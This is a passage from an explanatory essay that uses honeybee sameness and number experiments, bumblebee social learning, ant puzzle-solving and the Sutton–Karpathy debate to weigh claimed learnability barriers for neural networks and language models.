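| No network of artificial units can do it, whatever its size and design | Refuted only if such units can replace the neurons involved. The evidence is good for a few fly circuits and indirect for human thought |
| No transformer can do it in a single pass | Not touched, because brains have loops and can keep working on a problem |
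| Gradient descent cannot find suitable weights | Not touched, because evolution did not use gradient descent, and nobody has shown that brains do |
| No search can find a suitable network with the computation available to developers | Weakened, but the cost of evolution's search and the part played by luck are unknown |
| No method can learn to imitate people from examples of their behaviour | Not touched. The proof fails for Guerzhoy's reason |

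Even the first row depends on the animal really doing the task. A fly that extends its mouthparts towards sugar clearly detects sugar, but it takes much more careful experiments to show that an insect has grasped an abstract relation such as sameness rather than learned which pictures lead to food.

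## Honeybees, image networks and the idea of sameness

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and four colleagues reported that honeybees can learn to pick whichever of two patterns matches one they have just seen, even when the patterns are new to them. In 2018 another team reported that image-recognition networks struggled to tell whether two shapes were the same, and noted that even insects can learn such relations. Other researchers later trained image networks differently and worked out how a bee might do its task, which made the two results much weaker evidence that networks fall short of animals.

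### Matching in a Y-maze

A honeybee's brain takes up about one cubic millimetre and has fewer than a million neurons, as Giurfa notes in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (2021). In the 2001 experiment, each bee entered a Y-shaped maze through a hole marked with a sample, such as a blue disc, which never brought a reward itself. The bee then had to choose between two arms, one blue and one yellow, and only the blue arm led to sugar water. On other visits the sample was yellow, and so was the arm with the sugar. The correct arm also changed sides at random, so a bee that always flew to blue or always turned left would have been right only half the time. Psychologists call this task delayed matching to sample. Other bees had to learn to choose the arm that differed from the sample.

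Training took 60 trials. Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, give the bees' average score as around 75%. Bees can learn that a single odour means food in about three trials, so matching is hard for them.

Success with blue and yellow alone would prove little, because there are only four combinations of sample and arm, and a bee could learn separately what to do in each. Cope and colleagues point out that this is the exclusive-or problem, which a network with one hidden layer can solve. The transfer tests are the important evidence. Bees trained on colours had to match vertical and horizontal stripes they had not seen in training, and they chose the matching stripes. They got no reward during these tests, so they could not have learned the answers there.

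The rule also carried over from stripes to colours. *Small Brains, Smart Minds* (2003), by Srinivasan and Zhang, who were part of the 2001 team, reports that bees trained to match odours could immediately match colours. Bees trained to choose the colour that differed also chose the stripes that differed. Giurfa's *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (2025) explains that the sample sizes count choices, and one bee can make many, so they should be read with some care.

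Critics proposed that the bees were only showing flower constancy, a forager's habit of sticking to one kind of flower only as long as it provides food. Giurfa replies that the sample in the maze never provided any. Flower constancy also can't explain how bees learn to choose the pattern that differs from the sample. His reply seems right, but it rules out only one simple explanation.

### Why image networks found it hard

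A standard test for image networks is the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which François Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. In each of its 23 tasks, a hidden rule divides pictures of simple outlines into two groups. Some rules concern position, such as whether one shape is inside another, and others concern whether shapes are the same. Convolutional networks, which had done very well at recognising objects, mostly failed on these tasks in early tests, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025).

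Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre found in 2018 that the tasks about sameness were especially difficult for these networks. They also made their own images to control how much the images varied. The networks failed when there was too much variety to memorise.

A small example shows why memorising doesn't work. Suppose each shape is a four-by-four grid of black or white squares. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible shapes, so a network that memorised each matching pair would need 65,536 templates, even if the shapes never moved. A network that compares the two grids square by square needs only 16 comparisons, each an exclusive-or, and the shapes match if all 16 give 0. Suitable weights therefore exist, and the difficulty is getting training to find them.

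When Kim, Ricci and Serre separated the shapes before giving them to the network, the task became trivial. They suggested that animals separate objects through attention, working memory and other feedback, which feedforward networks lack because information passes through them only once, from input to output.

### Learning the relation or the look of the pictures

Other researchers soon got convolutional networks to judge sameness in pictures like those in their training data. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers (2022) then trained networks on the first SVRT task, which asks whether two outlines are the same, and tested them on other kinds of pictures that followed the same rule. The networks tended to be right about other closed shapes, regular or irregular, but wrong about pictures made of lines or arrows, so what they had learned about sameness depended on how the pictures looked.

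*The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes a test of designs meant to fix this problem. Some represent each object separately, some examine parts of the picture in turn, and others have a memory they can write to. Some did better than others on particular kinds of picture, but none succeeded on every kind.

Pretraining on large image collections helped more. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained this way and trained them further to judge sameness. Certain transformers then judged unfamiliar kinds of picture with near-perfect accuracy. Abstract shapes without colour or texture worked best for the extra training, perhaps because they leave the network with fewer clues other than shape.

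In 2025, *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* showed that convolutional designs that generalised poorly after ordinary training could succeed with meta-learning, the method Lake and Baroni had used with invented languages. Only the training had changed, so the earlier failures came from a learnability barrier.

The 2026 ARC scores are weaker evidence on this point. Many ARC puzzles require noticing that two shapes match, but language models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, so they don't have to find the shapes in a photograph or drawing.

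These results undermine the explanation that Kim, Ricci and Serre proposed in 2018. Animals may well use feedback to judge sameness, and it may help networks too, but networks without it have now learned the relation. The comparison with bees was also uneven. An SVRT picture shows both shapes at once, in unpredictable positions. In the maze, the bee saw one pattern at the entrance and the others later, in separate arms, so the patterns were already separated, much as Kim, Ricci and Serre had separated them for their network.

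### A bee that only notices what is new

Cope and colleagues built a computer model of a bee that learns to match without comparing two patterns. The model copies the known wiring of the mushroom bodies, the learning centres of the insect brain. Information about sights and smells reaches many neurons called Kenyon cells, which connect to a few output neurons. In the model, some outputs make the bee enter the arm it is facing ("go") and others make it hold back ("no-go").

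The model works as follows:

1. The sample at the entrance activates a small set of Kenyon cells.
2. These cells respond more weakly if the bee sees the same pattern again soon. Recordings from real bees show a drop of up to 50%, and the model multiplies the cells' response by 0.7.
3. A few inhibitory neurons receive the summed activity of all the Kenyon cells. They fire only if the total is high, so a new pattern triggers them and a repeated one does not.
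4. When they fire, they suppress the "go" neurons by an amount that depends on an adjustable weight w. The larger w is, the less likely the bee is to enter an arm with a new pattern.
5. If the bee enters such an arm, the result changes w.

The change in w is

Δw = −λ(R − ⅔),

where λ is 0.03 and R is 1 if the bee finds sugar and 0 if it doesn't. Finding no sugar behind a new pattern therefore raises w by 0.02, and finding sugar lowers it by 0.01. A bee that chooses a repeated pattern learns nothing here, because the inhibitory neurons are silent.

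When the rule is to match, the new pattern is always wrong. Each mistake raises w, and the bee learns to avoid new patterns. When the rule is to choose the pattern that differs, each success lowers w, and the bee learns to approach new patterns. The inhibitory neurons respond to total activity, not to which cells are active, so what the bee learned with colours also works for stripes.

Even a rough preference produces scores like those of real bees. The simulated bee faces one arm at random and either enters or looks again. If it enters on half of its looks at a repeated pattern and a sixth of its looks at a new one, it will end up in the matching arm with probability ½ / (½ + ⅙), which is 75%.

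Cope and colleagues explain why learning in the Kenyon cells' own connections could not teach a bee about repetition. If learning changed only the connections from active cells, the bee would learn about blue or yellow rather than repetition. If it changed all connections to the "go" neurons together, new patterns would always have the stronger effect, and the bee could never learn to prefer the repeated one.

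Researchers have usually attributed learning about sameness to top-down control, in which a higher brain area directs simpler processes. In monkeys, activity in the prefrontal cortex correlates with success on matching tasks. Bees have nothing like a prefrontal cortex, and the model has no higher area. Instead, its inhibitory neurons work alongside the ordinary learning pathway.

### How well the model fits

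The full model has 144 input neurons, 5,000 Kenyon cells, six inhibitory neurons and eight outputs. Cope and colleagues made 360 versions with different random wiring and trained each for 60 trials. The simulated bees learned both rules at about the same rate as real bees and transferred them to new patterns. When the team froze the weights from the inhibitory neurons, the simulated bees no longer transferred the rules.

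Without any retuning, the network also learned simpler tasks that bees can do, and an exclusive-or task in which each of two odours brings sugar on its own but the two together do not. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* describes an experiment in which real bees failed to learn this task after researchers blocked their mushroom bodies with an anaesthetic, although they could still learn an unambiguous task with odours. That fits the idea that mushroom bodies do more than link one odour with one reward. But the experiment didn't test matching, so it is only indirect evidence for this explanation of sameness.

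The good fit comes partly from the researchers' choices. They tuned the threshold of the inhibitory neurons so that only new patterns would trigger them, which means the network didn't have to learn to detect novelty. They also gave each pattern its own group of eight input neurons, all about equally active. A real bee first has to recognise the pattern from different distances and angles. Real patterns also differ in strength, and a vivid repeated pattern might excite the Kenyon cells more than a faint new one. If bees rely on this mechanism alone, such a pair should confuse them.

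The model predicts that bees initially prefer new patterns. Cope and colleagues see signs of this in the 2001 data, but Giurfa writes that the first choices in some of these tasks were random.

The evidence about memory is mixed too. *Visual working memory in decision making by honey bees* (Zhang, Bock and colleagues, 2005) reports that bees match less accurately as the delay after the sample grows. Giurfa puts the limit of this memory at about five seconds. A fading trace explains why there is a limit, but the Kenyon cells' weaker response lasts for several minutes, so something else must make the bees fail so soon.

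Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is harder for the model to explain. They showed bees two samples in a row, 50 centimetres apart, and rewarded them for matching the first. The bees were right 73% of the time, and about 65% of the time with new patterns. Both patterns in the decision chamber were repeats, and the model gives every repeat the same reduced response, so the model could not tell them apart. A version in which the response recovered gradually might distinguish them, because the older sample would produce a slightly stronger response.

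Cope and colleagues don't claim to have explained every kind of sameness. They note that capuchin monkeys can match after long delays, which a temporary drop in activity can't explain. They showed that a bee could learn the 2001 task in this way, but not that bees do. Arena and colleagues had already built another model that could match and transfer, and its Kenyon cells responded more strongly to repeats. The recordings from real insects count against that model, and so does its speed, because it learned in three trials what takes bees 60. The transfer test percentages alone would not have ruled it out.

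### Counting one item at a time

Bees can also match by number. According to *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, about 20 bees trained for three days to match samples of two or three dots, and their scores levelled off at around 70%. Giurfa reports that they could then match new items by number even when the colours, shapes and arrangement changed. They sometimes failed with four items and did worse with more.

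*Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* describes several later experiments. In one, bees learned to choose the smaller of two numbers between one and four. They then chose a blank card over a card with one item, and did so more reliably when the other card had six items. In another, bees had to add or subtract one depending on the colour of the sample. Bees also learned to match a symbol to a number, but bees trained this way couldn't match the number to the symbol. This suggests that they had learned a one-way association rather than what the symbol stood for.

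Such counting may need very few neurons. People can take in a few dots at a glance, but bees fly close to a display and inspect the items one after another. The bee's eye therefore receives a series of changes, one for each item. To count them, a network has to respond to each change and keep a running total. In 2019, Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka simulated a network of four neurons that could tell small numbers apart in this way. The network didn't have to fly the bee or find the dots, so the result applies only to the counting itself. Scanning helps a bee in roughly the way that written steps help a transformer, because it lets a small circuit do a long task one part at a time.

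Some bees that pass number tasks may be using visual cues rather than counting. Displays with more items usually also have more edges and finer detail. In 2021 HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues trained bees on a standard number task, and further tests showed that the bees had relied on such differences. A simple network that used the same cues reproduced results that other researchers had taken as signs of counting. The experimenters who tested bees with a blank card had tried to rule out these cues, but controlling all of them at once is difficult.

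Scanning may also explain how bees learn "above" and "below". Bees trained to choose displays with a target above a bar still do so when the target is new. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task Into a Simple Discrimination Task* describes how bees make regular flight movements and inspect the parts of a display in order. A bee that always looked at the lower item first would only need to check whether it was the bar. The target could be anything, so choosing correctly with a new one would not be evidence that the bee understood "above".

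This habit could also help bees judge sameness. Giurfa describes an experiment in which bees saw three coloured discs at once, two of them identical, and learned to choose either the odd one or one of the pair. A bee that inspected the discs one at a time could use the novelty signal in Cope and colleagues' model, because the second disc of the pair would be a repeat. Giurfa suggests that the bees may instead have been distinguishing one item from two. Nobody has established which method they used.

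### Morgan's canon

These explanations follow Morgan's canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s and which is the usual basis for simple-mechanism arguments. Under this rule, nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it adequately. The canon therefore favours a novelty signal over a concept of sameness, and a change in contrast over a concept of number.

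The canon works only if processes can be reliably ranked as higher or lower, and Cope and colleagues doubt that they can. People have ranked concepts of sameness as high because they associated them with large brains. If adding a few neurons to an ordinary learning circuit is enough for learning about sameness, the ability may be old and common, and the canon gives no reason to deny it to bees.

It also isn't always clear which explanation is simpler. Menzel and Giurfa (2006), in *Dimensions of Cognition in an Insect, the Honeybee*, discuss whether bees navigate using separate routines or something like a map. Many researchers preferred the routines because each one is simple, but a single map might store many journeys more compactly than a long list of routines. Menzel and Giurfa agree that preferring simple explanations guards against careless interpretation, but they don't think it rules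 out proposing complex processes.

Researchers rarely apply Morgan's canon to people. A person in a Y-maze could choose the matching pattern just because it looked familiar, yet nobody would conclude that she lacked the idea of sameness. Morgan gave a good reason for this difference in a later edition of his book, where he added that a higher explanation is acceptable if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process. An adult can state the rule, remember it for a year and notice that two pairs of objects are alike because neither pair matches, whereas no bee has done anything similar.

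The evidence about infants is less clear. Marcus concluded that seven-month-olds had learned a rule with variables, but a response that weakens when a syllable repeats would also distinguish "ga ti ti" from "ga ti ga". That response would also have to depend on when the repetition occurs to explain why infants can tell AAB from ABB. Critics would probably have raised this explanation before accepting that bees had learned a rule.

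People apply the canon unevenly to machines. Some critics assume that any correct answer from a network comes from a shallow trick, while some enthusiasts take a high score as proof that the network has grasped the relation. Puebla and Bowers took a better approach by testing a specific shallow explanation, that the networks had learned what the training pictures looked like. They tested it by changing how the pictures looked. Tartaglini and colleagues' best networks passed a test of this kind, so that explanation fits them much less well.

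By this standard, bees' transfer from odours to colours is strong evidence, because it is a bigger jump than any change of drawing style. But the jump is easy if bees have a novelty signal, because that signal doesn't depend on what the stimulus is. The evidence is also limited in range, since researchers have tested bees with only a few colours, patterns and odours.

The simple-mechanism argument therefore shows that a bee can pass a transfer test without representing sameness as a person does, but it doesn't show that bees have no concept of sameness. Giurfa counts an animal as having the concept if it chooses by the relation and applies the rule to new items, which Cope and colleagues' simulated bees do. Someone who requires the animal to remember two things and compare them will say the simulated bees lack the concept, and will want more evidence about real bees. This part of the disagreement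 is about the meaning of "concept" rather than what bees can do.

The definition of sameness matters less for claims about barriers. A network of about 5,000 simple units can learn a relation and apply it to new items, so neither a large network nor a cortex is necessary. But Cope and colleagues built in the structure that made this possible, and the bee's movements present the patterns one at a time. Image networks had many more units but failed until researchers separated the shapes for them or changed the training.

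The mistakes that a bee, a person and a pretrained transformer make might show whether they judge sameness in the same way, which high scores can't show. For example, a vivid repeated pattern beside a faint new one should mislead an animal that relies on a novelty signal, but it should give little trouble to one that remembers the sample and compares the patterns with it.

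## Bumblebees that learn from one another

The honeybees in the Y-maze learned alone, by entering an arm and finding sugar or nothing, but bees also learn from one another. This matters for barrier claims because a bee that can't work out a task by itself may still learn it from a bee that has mastered it. Lars Chittka of Queen Mary University of London and his colleagues have studied such learning in bumblebees with three artificial tasks. In the last, some bees learned to open a box that no bee had opened without help.

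### Pulling strings

In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (2016), Alem, Perry and colleagues first taught bees that blue discs held sugar water. They then put the discs under a transparent table that was too low for a bee to squeeze under. A string from each disc stuck out at the edge, and a bee had to pull it to get the sugar.

None of 291 untrained bees managed this in their first five minutes. Twenty-five of them got another five minutes, and two succeeded after trying many methods and moving the string by accident. These two were unusually exploratory, which fits the finding of a preprint on a related species, *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less* (McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues, 2026).

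Training in small steps worked better. The team moved the disc further under the table at each stage, and 23 of 40 bees learned to pull the string after about five hours on average.

Other bees learned by watching. The team shut each of 25 untrained bees in a small clear-sided chamber while trained bees pulled strings ten times nearby. When released, 15 of the 25 got the sugar within five minutes. But they took three minutes on average, compared with 22 seconds for experienced bees, so they probably hadn't learned the technique itself by watching.

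Three further tests support this reading:

- When the string was where they had seen it, 92% of observers flew straight to that side of the table. When the team moved it to another side, none of the observers got the sugar.
- When most of the string lay coiled under the table, so that the first tugs did not move the disc, all 27 observers failed.
- When an experimenter moved the disc with a hidden thread and there was no demonstrator, all 15 observers failed. They may simply not have looked, since the team couldn't film which way they faced.

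Alem and colleagues conclude that observers learned where to go and became interested in the string, then learned to pull it by trial and error. A tug brought the disc closer, which encouraged another tug.

That was enough for the skill to spread. The team put one trained bee in each of three colonies and let foragers into the test arena two at a time. After 150 paired visits per colony, 54 of 104 foragers had learned to pull strings. In three colonies without a trained bee, none of about 165 foragers did. One of the trained bees died after 58 visits, but the skill kept spreading in her colony because bees that had learned from her were now demonstrating it to others.

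### Local customs

In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (2023), Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues used a box that bees could open in two ways. A bee could push a red tab clockwise or a blue tab anticlockwise to turn the clear lid and reach the same sugar. The team put one trained bee in each of six colonies. Three of these bees pushed the red tab and three pushed the blue.

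The 22 other bees that learned to open boxes used the method they were shown for 98.6% of their openings on average, although 12 of them tried the other method at least once. In four colonies without a trained bee, 14 bees also learned to open boxes, but once they had learned, they typically opened about one a day, compared with 28 for learners in the colonies with a trained bee. These 14 bees mostly pushed the blue tab, probably because bumblebees like blue, so colour preference can't explain why the colonies with a red-pushing demonstrator preferred red.

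The team then gave each of two larger groups two demonstrators of each method. By the twelfth day, learners in one group used the red tab for 97% of their openings, while those in the other had come to prefer the blue tab. Bees that opened many boxes generally settled on one method and kept to it. The balance between methods in each group shifted because some experienced bees stopped foraging and new learners formed their own habits. A group can therefore develop a custom without any of its members conforming to the majority.

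### A box that no bee opened alone

Some bees had solved each of these puzzles without a demonstrator, so demonstrators may only have helped other bees learn sooner or better. Bridges, Royka and colleagues therefore made a harder box for *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024). A bee now had to push aside a blue tab, for no reward, before it could push the red tab and reach the sugar.

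Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third had the same access for 24 days. No bee opened a box, though one pushed a blue tab all the way, and the colonies gradually lost interest. The 24-day trial gave the bees ample time, since an earlier study had found that bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average.

Training demonstrators was also difficult. Bees readily learned to push the red tab but wouldn't touch the blue one until the team put extra sugar beneath it. The team then had to remove this sugar gradually and increase the final reward, because otherwise the bees gave up. Training took about two days, compared with several hours for the 2023 box.

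Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes each. After the thirtieth session, each was tested alone on a box with no sugar in it, and those that failed got up to two more tests. Five passed, three at the first attempt. None had received sugar for pushing the blue tab, and they had spent at most about 13 hours with the boxes, far less time than the colonies that failed.

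The skill was still fragile, and only two of the five bees opened ten or more boxes in later solo sessions, though these sessions lasted at most 100 minutes in total. The team also excluded the results of two bees it had used to try out the procedure.

### From following to learning

Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew around, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the red tab and the outer wall, moving both tabs in one go. Five of the ten observers with a squeezing demonstrator succeeded, and none of the five with the other kind did. If technique made no difference, all five successes would still have fallen in the group of ten about 8% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

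The difference makes sense if bees learn by association:

1. An observer gets sugar beside a bee that has opened a box, and so comes to associate other bees with sugar.
2. It follows the demonstrator closely across the box, often touching it.
3. If the demonstrator squeezes through, the follower squeezes along the same path.
4. Sugar appears moments later, soon enough for the follower to associate its own movement with the reward.

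The first step comes from the string experiment, where bees first shared sugar that other bees had pulled out and then started to follow those bees. Bridges and colleagues use the other steps to explain the 2024 result. When a demonstrator pushes the tabs separately, too much time and movement separate the first push from the sugar.

On this account the observer doesn't need to understand the tabs or imitate anyone, which is consistent with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that imitation is not a basic way for animals to learn. Successful observers did follow their demonstrators for longer, about 35 seconds per session compared with 16 for the others, but with so few bees the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

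Giurfa (2012) had already asked, in *Social Learning in Insects*, whether such learning needs more than simple association. He discusses an experiment in which bumblebees landed on an unfamiliar kind of flower if another bee was already on it, and later did the same with a flower of a different colour. He explains this by second-order conditioning. A bee first learns to associate other bees with nectar. When it then sees a bee on a yellow flower, yellow becomes attractive through its link with bees. Honeybees are known to learn in this way. After one smell has been paired with sugar, and a second smell with the first, they respond to the second.

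Giurfa thinks that simple associations could explain most, and perhaps all, of the cases known in 2012. In one of these cases, crickets learned to hide under leaves from spiders after spending time with crickets that were already hiding.

Second-order conditioning explains why a flower becomes attractive, but not how a bee learns a new action. Explaining the later experiments also requires trial and error, which Giurfa counts as elementary too. So these bees probably did nothing beyond elementary learning. A stronger test would have observers watch the two-step box from behind a screen, as in the string experiment. If they then opened it, following another bee could not explain their success.

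Morgan's canon would favour the associative account, but the result isn't trivial even if the mechanism is simple. No bee learned to open the two-step box unless it had either a demonstrator or the temporary sugar under the blue tab.

### Is it cumulative culture?

In this research, culture means behaviour that animals learn from one another and that persists in a group. It is cumulative when later animals improve on what earlier ones passed on. Many researchers add that human culture has accumulated things no individual could invent in a lifetime, and that no other species can learn such things.

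Prothom Alo's *Not just humans*, a story from the news agency AFP, reports that the team called its result the first demonstration of cumulative culture in an invertebrate. The paper more cautiously claims that bees learned from others something they could not discover alone, and says the team did not study whether the behaviour would last in a group.

The most basic objection is that nothing accumulated. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* describes four core criteria: individuals introduce variation by interacting, they pass it on through social learning, performance improves, and the process repeats over generations. The two-step box experiment clearly meets only the second. People designed the solution, and no bee improved it. The skill passed along one chain of four bees, but the team retrained the middle two before they served as demonstrators.

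Unlike the bees, homing pigeons have improved on what they learned from one another. When researchers repeatedly replaced one member of a pair with a new bird, the pairs found more efficient routes sooner than fixed pairs or single birds did. That experiment appears on a published list of cases that meet all four criteria, though critics dispute it. But a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route, whereas one bee apparently couldn't have discovered what the bees learned. The paper on artificial navigators found that routes can improve over generations without sophisticated communication or thought, so such improvement may need no more intelligence than the bees' learning did.

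It is also uncertain whether a lone bee could learn to open the two-step box. In the string experiment, about 165 foragers in three colonies failed to solve the task alone, but two bees from another colony solved it, so failures in three colonies don't prove that a task is impossible. Bridges and colleagues accept that one bee in a million might open the box. Still, the difficulty of training demonstrators is separate evidence that the task is exceptionally hard. It also suggests why, since bees seem not to learn actions that bring no reward.

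A third objection is that a bee that follows another through a gap and finds sugar hasn't obviously copied know-how. The "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, tested in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, holds that apes don't copy know-how from one another either. Seeing others may prompt them to try something, but each ape works out the method again for itself. Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, defend the importance of such copying against the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks researchers exaggerate its role even in people. If Sterelny is right, this objection is much weaker.

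The chimpanzee study appeared on the same day as the bee study and had a similar design. Scientific American's *Scientists Thought Only Humans Learn Complex Behaviors from Others. They Were Wrong* describes a box that held peanuts. To open it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of 66 chimpanzees succeeded in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned how within five weeks. The primatologist Kathelijne Koops, who took part in neither study, found both convincing.

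The bee result counts against the proposal that only people can learn from others what they could not discover alone. Calling the result cumulative culture, however, claims too much.

### Behaviour that bees are born with

Social insects can build nests many thousands of times larger than themselves, and leafcutter ants grow fungus on the leaves they collect. Biologists have long regarded such behaviour as mostly inborn. If so, it evolved over many generations and individual workers had little to discover. Nest building would then be good evidence that small networks of neurons can produce complex behaviour, but weak evidence that they can learn it.

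Learned and inborn behaviour overlap. Honeybees dance to tell nestmates where food is, and they learn part of the dance from other bees. A learned habit can also become inborn through the Baldwin effect. If a habit is useful, natural selection favours animals that pick it up easily, until their descendants hardly need to learn it. A scientist quoted in The Press and Journal suggests that nest designs may first have spread as learned habits, when bees and wasps copied clever innovators.

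The experiments don't test that idea, because they show only that one living species can pass on a new skill, not that its ancestors did. In temperate climates, a bumblebee colony dies at the end of the season and only new queens survive, so any tradition among the workers would normally end with them. Longer-lived colonies, such as those of honeybees, are better places to look for lasting traditions.

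Inborn social behaviour can also seem more insightful than it is. Ants of several species try to free trapped nestmates, and earlier experiments suggested that they identify exactly what is holding the victim. Szczuka, Sochacka-Marlowe and colleagues (2024), in *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, tied a red wood ant down with a wire loop around its waist and put a second, harmless loop on its leg. The rescuers did not favour the loop that held the ant down. They may have been removing any foreign object from a nestmate's body, although other species may identify the restraint more precisely.

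### Ants and people with a T-shaped load

Groups can also solve a problem together without anyone learning a new skill. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues tested this in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. People and longhorn crazy ants, alone or in groups, had to move a large T-shaped object through a confined space, a version of the "piano movers puzzle". Both species ordinarily carry loads alone and together, so the same puzzle could test individuals and groups.

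Working in groups helped ants but not people. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that a group of people who could communicate did about as well as its average member, while Nautilus' *The collective power of ants* reports that people did better alone. Either way, a group would have done better by leaving the decisions to its best member.

Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that each person understands the puzzle and has different ideas about the right moves. Groups struggle to agree and often settle for bad solutions. In SciTechDaily, he describes an ant colony as a tightly knit society of sisters who have common interests and cooperate much more than they compete.

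The experiment is informative because it compares each species with itself as the group grows. It doesn't show that ants understand the puzzle better than people do. Groups often have an advantage merely because they get more attempts. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* controls for this by comparing real groups of monkeys with "virtual" ones, made by pooling the scores of monkeys that worked alone. The real groups still did better. A group of ants moving a single shared load can't make many separate attempts and keep the best, so its advantage must come from moving the load together.

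### One learner and a population

Suppose each bee has a probability p of discovering a skill alone. The probability that at least one of n bees discovers it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one bee in a hundred would discover string pulling on her own, a colony with 100 foragers has a 63% chance of including at least one that would. Other bees can then learn from her, as about half the foragers did in the colonies with a trained bee. A test of a few isolated bees would probably find none that can solve the task, although the colony could end up with many that can.

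But if p is 0, the result is 0 for any number of bees. p seems to be close to 0 for the two-step box, where people had to find the solution and supply the temporary reward. The experiment shows that a bee can learn more with a teacher than alone, but it doesn't show that a population of bees could have made the same gain without outside help. Cumulative change might achieve this for some tasks, if each step is useful enough to spread before any bee discovers the next. Pushing the blue tab doesn't meet this condition because it yields nothing by itself.

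Living in a colony can also make it easier for bees to learn difficult tasks. Keasar, Pourtallier and Wajnberg (2023), in *Can sociality facilitate learning of complex tasks?*, modelled bees that choose between simple flowers and complicated ones, which hold more nectar but take practice. Each simulated bee learns alone, but all share the colony's food, so some can gather less while they practise because others bring in a steady supply. The model predicts that a long-lived colony with many foragers should put more effort into learning. Colony life isn't essential for this learning, however, and field data gave the model only limited support. Social bees made 52% of their visits to flowers of the complicated shape, compared with 32% for solitary bees, but the statistical analysis found no significant effect of social life on its own.

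In the terms used for networks, the lone bee's failure at the two-step box is a learnability barrier. Its brain can evidently control the whole sequence, since other bees of its species learned it, but sugar at the end isn't enough to teach the lone bee. Networks trained on parity with only the final answers failed in a similar way, and labels for the intermediate steps removed the difficulty. The extra sugar under the blue tab helped the demonstrators in much the same way. The observers learned the sequence without the extra sugar because following another bee brought the first step and the reward close together.

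A claim that a learner cannot acquire an ability therefore has to specify what the learner can learn from. A bumblebee can learn to open this box, for example, though it may well be unable to learn this by trial and error.

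## Learning throughout life: squirrels, zebras and language models

A bumblebee that has learned to open a box keeps learning for as long as she forages. A language model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it, but its weights normally don't change. Unless the software around it saves notes, it starts the same game as a beginner next time. In 2025 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that such a system is the wrong starting point for building intelligence. This is a broad shortfall argument because it concerns how animals learn rather than any single thing they can do.

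### Sutton's squirrel

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he borrows from the computer scientist John McCarthy. Throughout its life, an animal repeatedly senses something, acts, and gets some reward or pain. Its knowledge is about which events follow which in this stream of experience, and what happens if it does a certain thing. It can therefore check what it knows against what happens next.

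On his account, a language model learns instead from text that shows what a person wrote in some situation, and training pushes it to write the same. It can then predict what a person would say, but not what the world will do in response. It has no goal that would make one answer better than another, and an unexpected reply doesn't change its weights.

Sutton thinks animals never learn from examples of what to do, since nobody gives an infant examples of how to move its muscles, and squirrels don't go to school. He regards language as a thin layer on top of what people share with other animals. He says that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

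Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. Sutton's answer is temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from situation s. When it moves on to situation s′ and receives reward r, it calculates

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a chess player estimates her chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece and raises her estimate to 0.7. Then δ is 0.2, and she becomes more likely to make such captures, even though the game isn't over yet.

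His last premise, which he calls the big world hypothesis, is that the world is so much larger than any mind that no training can cover the particular people, places and jobs an agent will meet. The agent therefore has to learn about them as it meets them.

Parts of Sutton's argument describe only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models are also trained on rewards, which do give them a goal, such as finding a proof. When Patel raised this, Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. That seems right about mathematics but less so about software agents, which run a program, get an unexpected error and try something else.

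Patel also objected that people learn a lot by imitation, since nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely. Sutton accepted this, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. The bumblebees that learned to open the two-step box fit his description fairly well. Sutton's claim that models don't learn while in use is harder to answer.

### Karpathy's zebra

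Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, replied in another interview (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*, October 2025) that a newborn zebra is on its feet and running after its mother within minutes. It can't have learned this by trial and error, so evolution must have built most of it in. Animals therefore don't start from nothing, and they don't learn everything from experience with a single algorithm.

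Engineers can't rerun evolution. Karpathy thinks training on internet text does a similar job badly, and calls it "crappy evolution". This training gives a network enough built-in knowledge and skill for reinforcement learning to work on. The result is a different kind of mind from an animal's, and he compares it to a ghost.

His own experience supports this. At OpenAI he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started from scratch, and its mostly random actions hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which have already learned what a web page is for.

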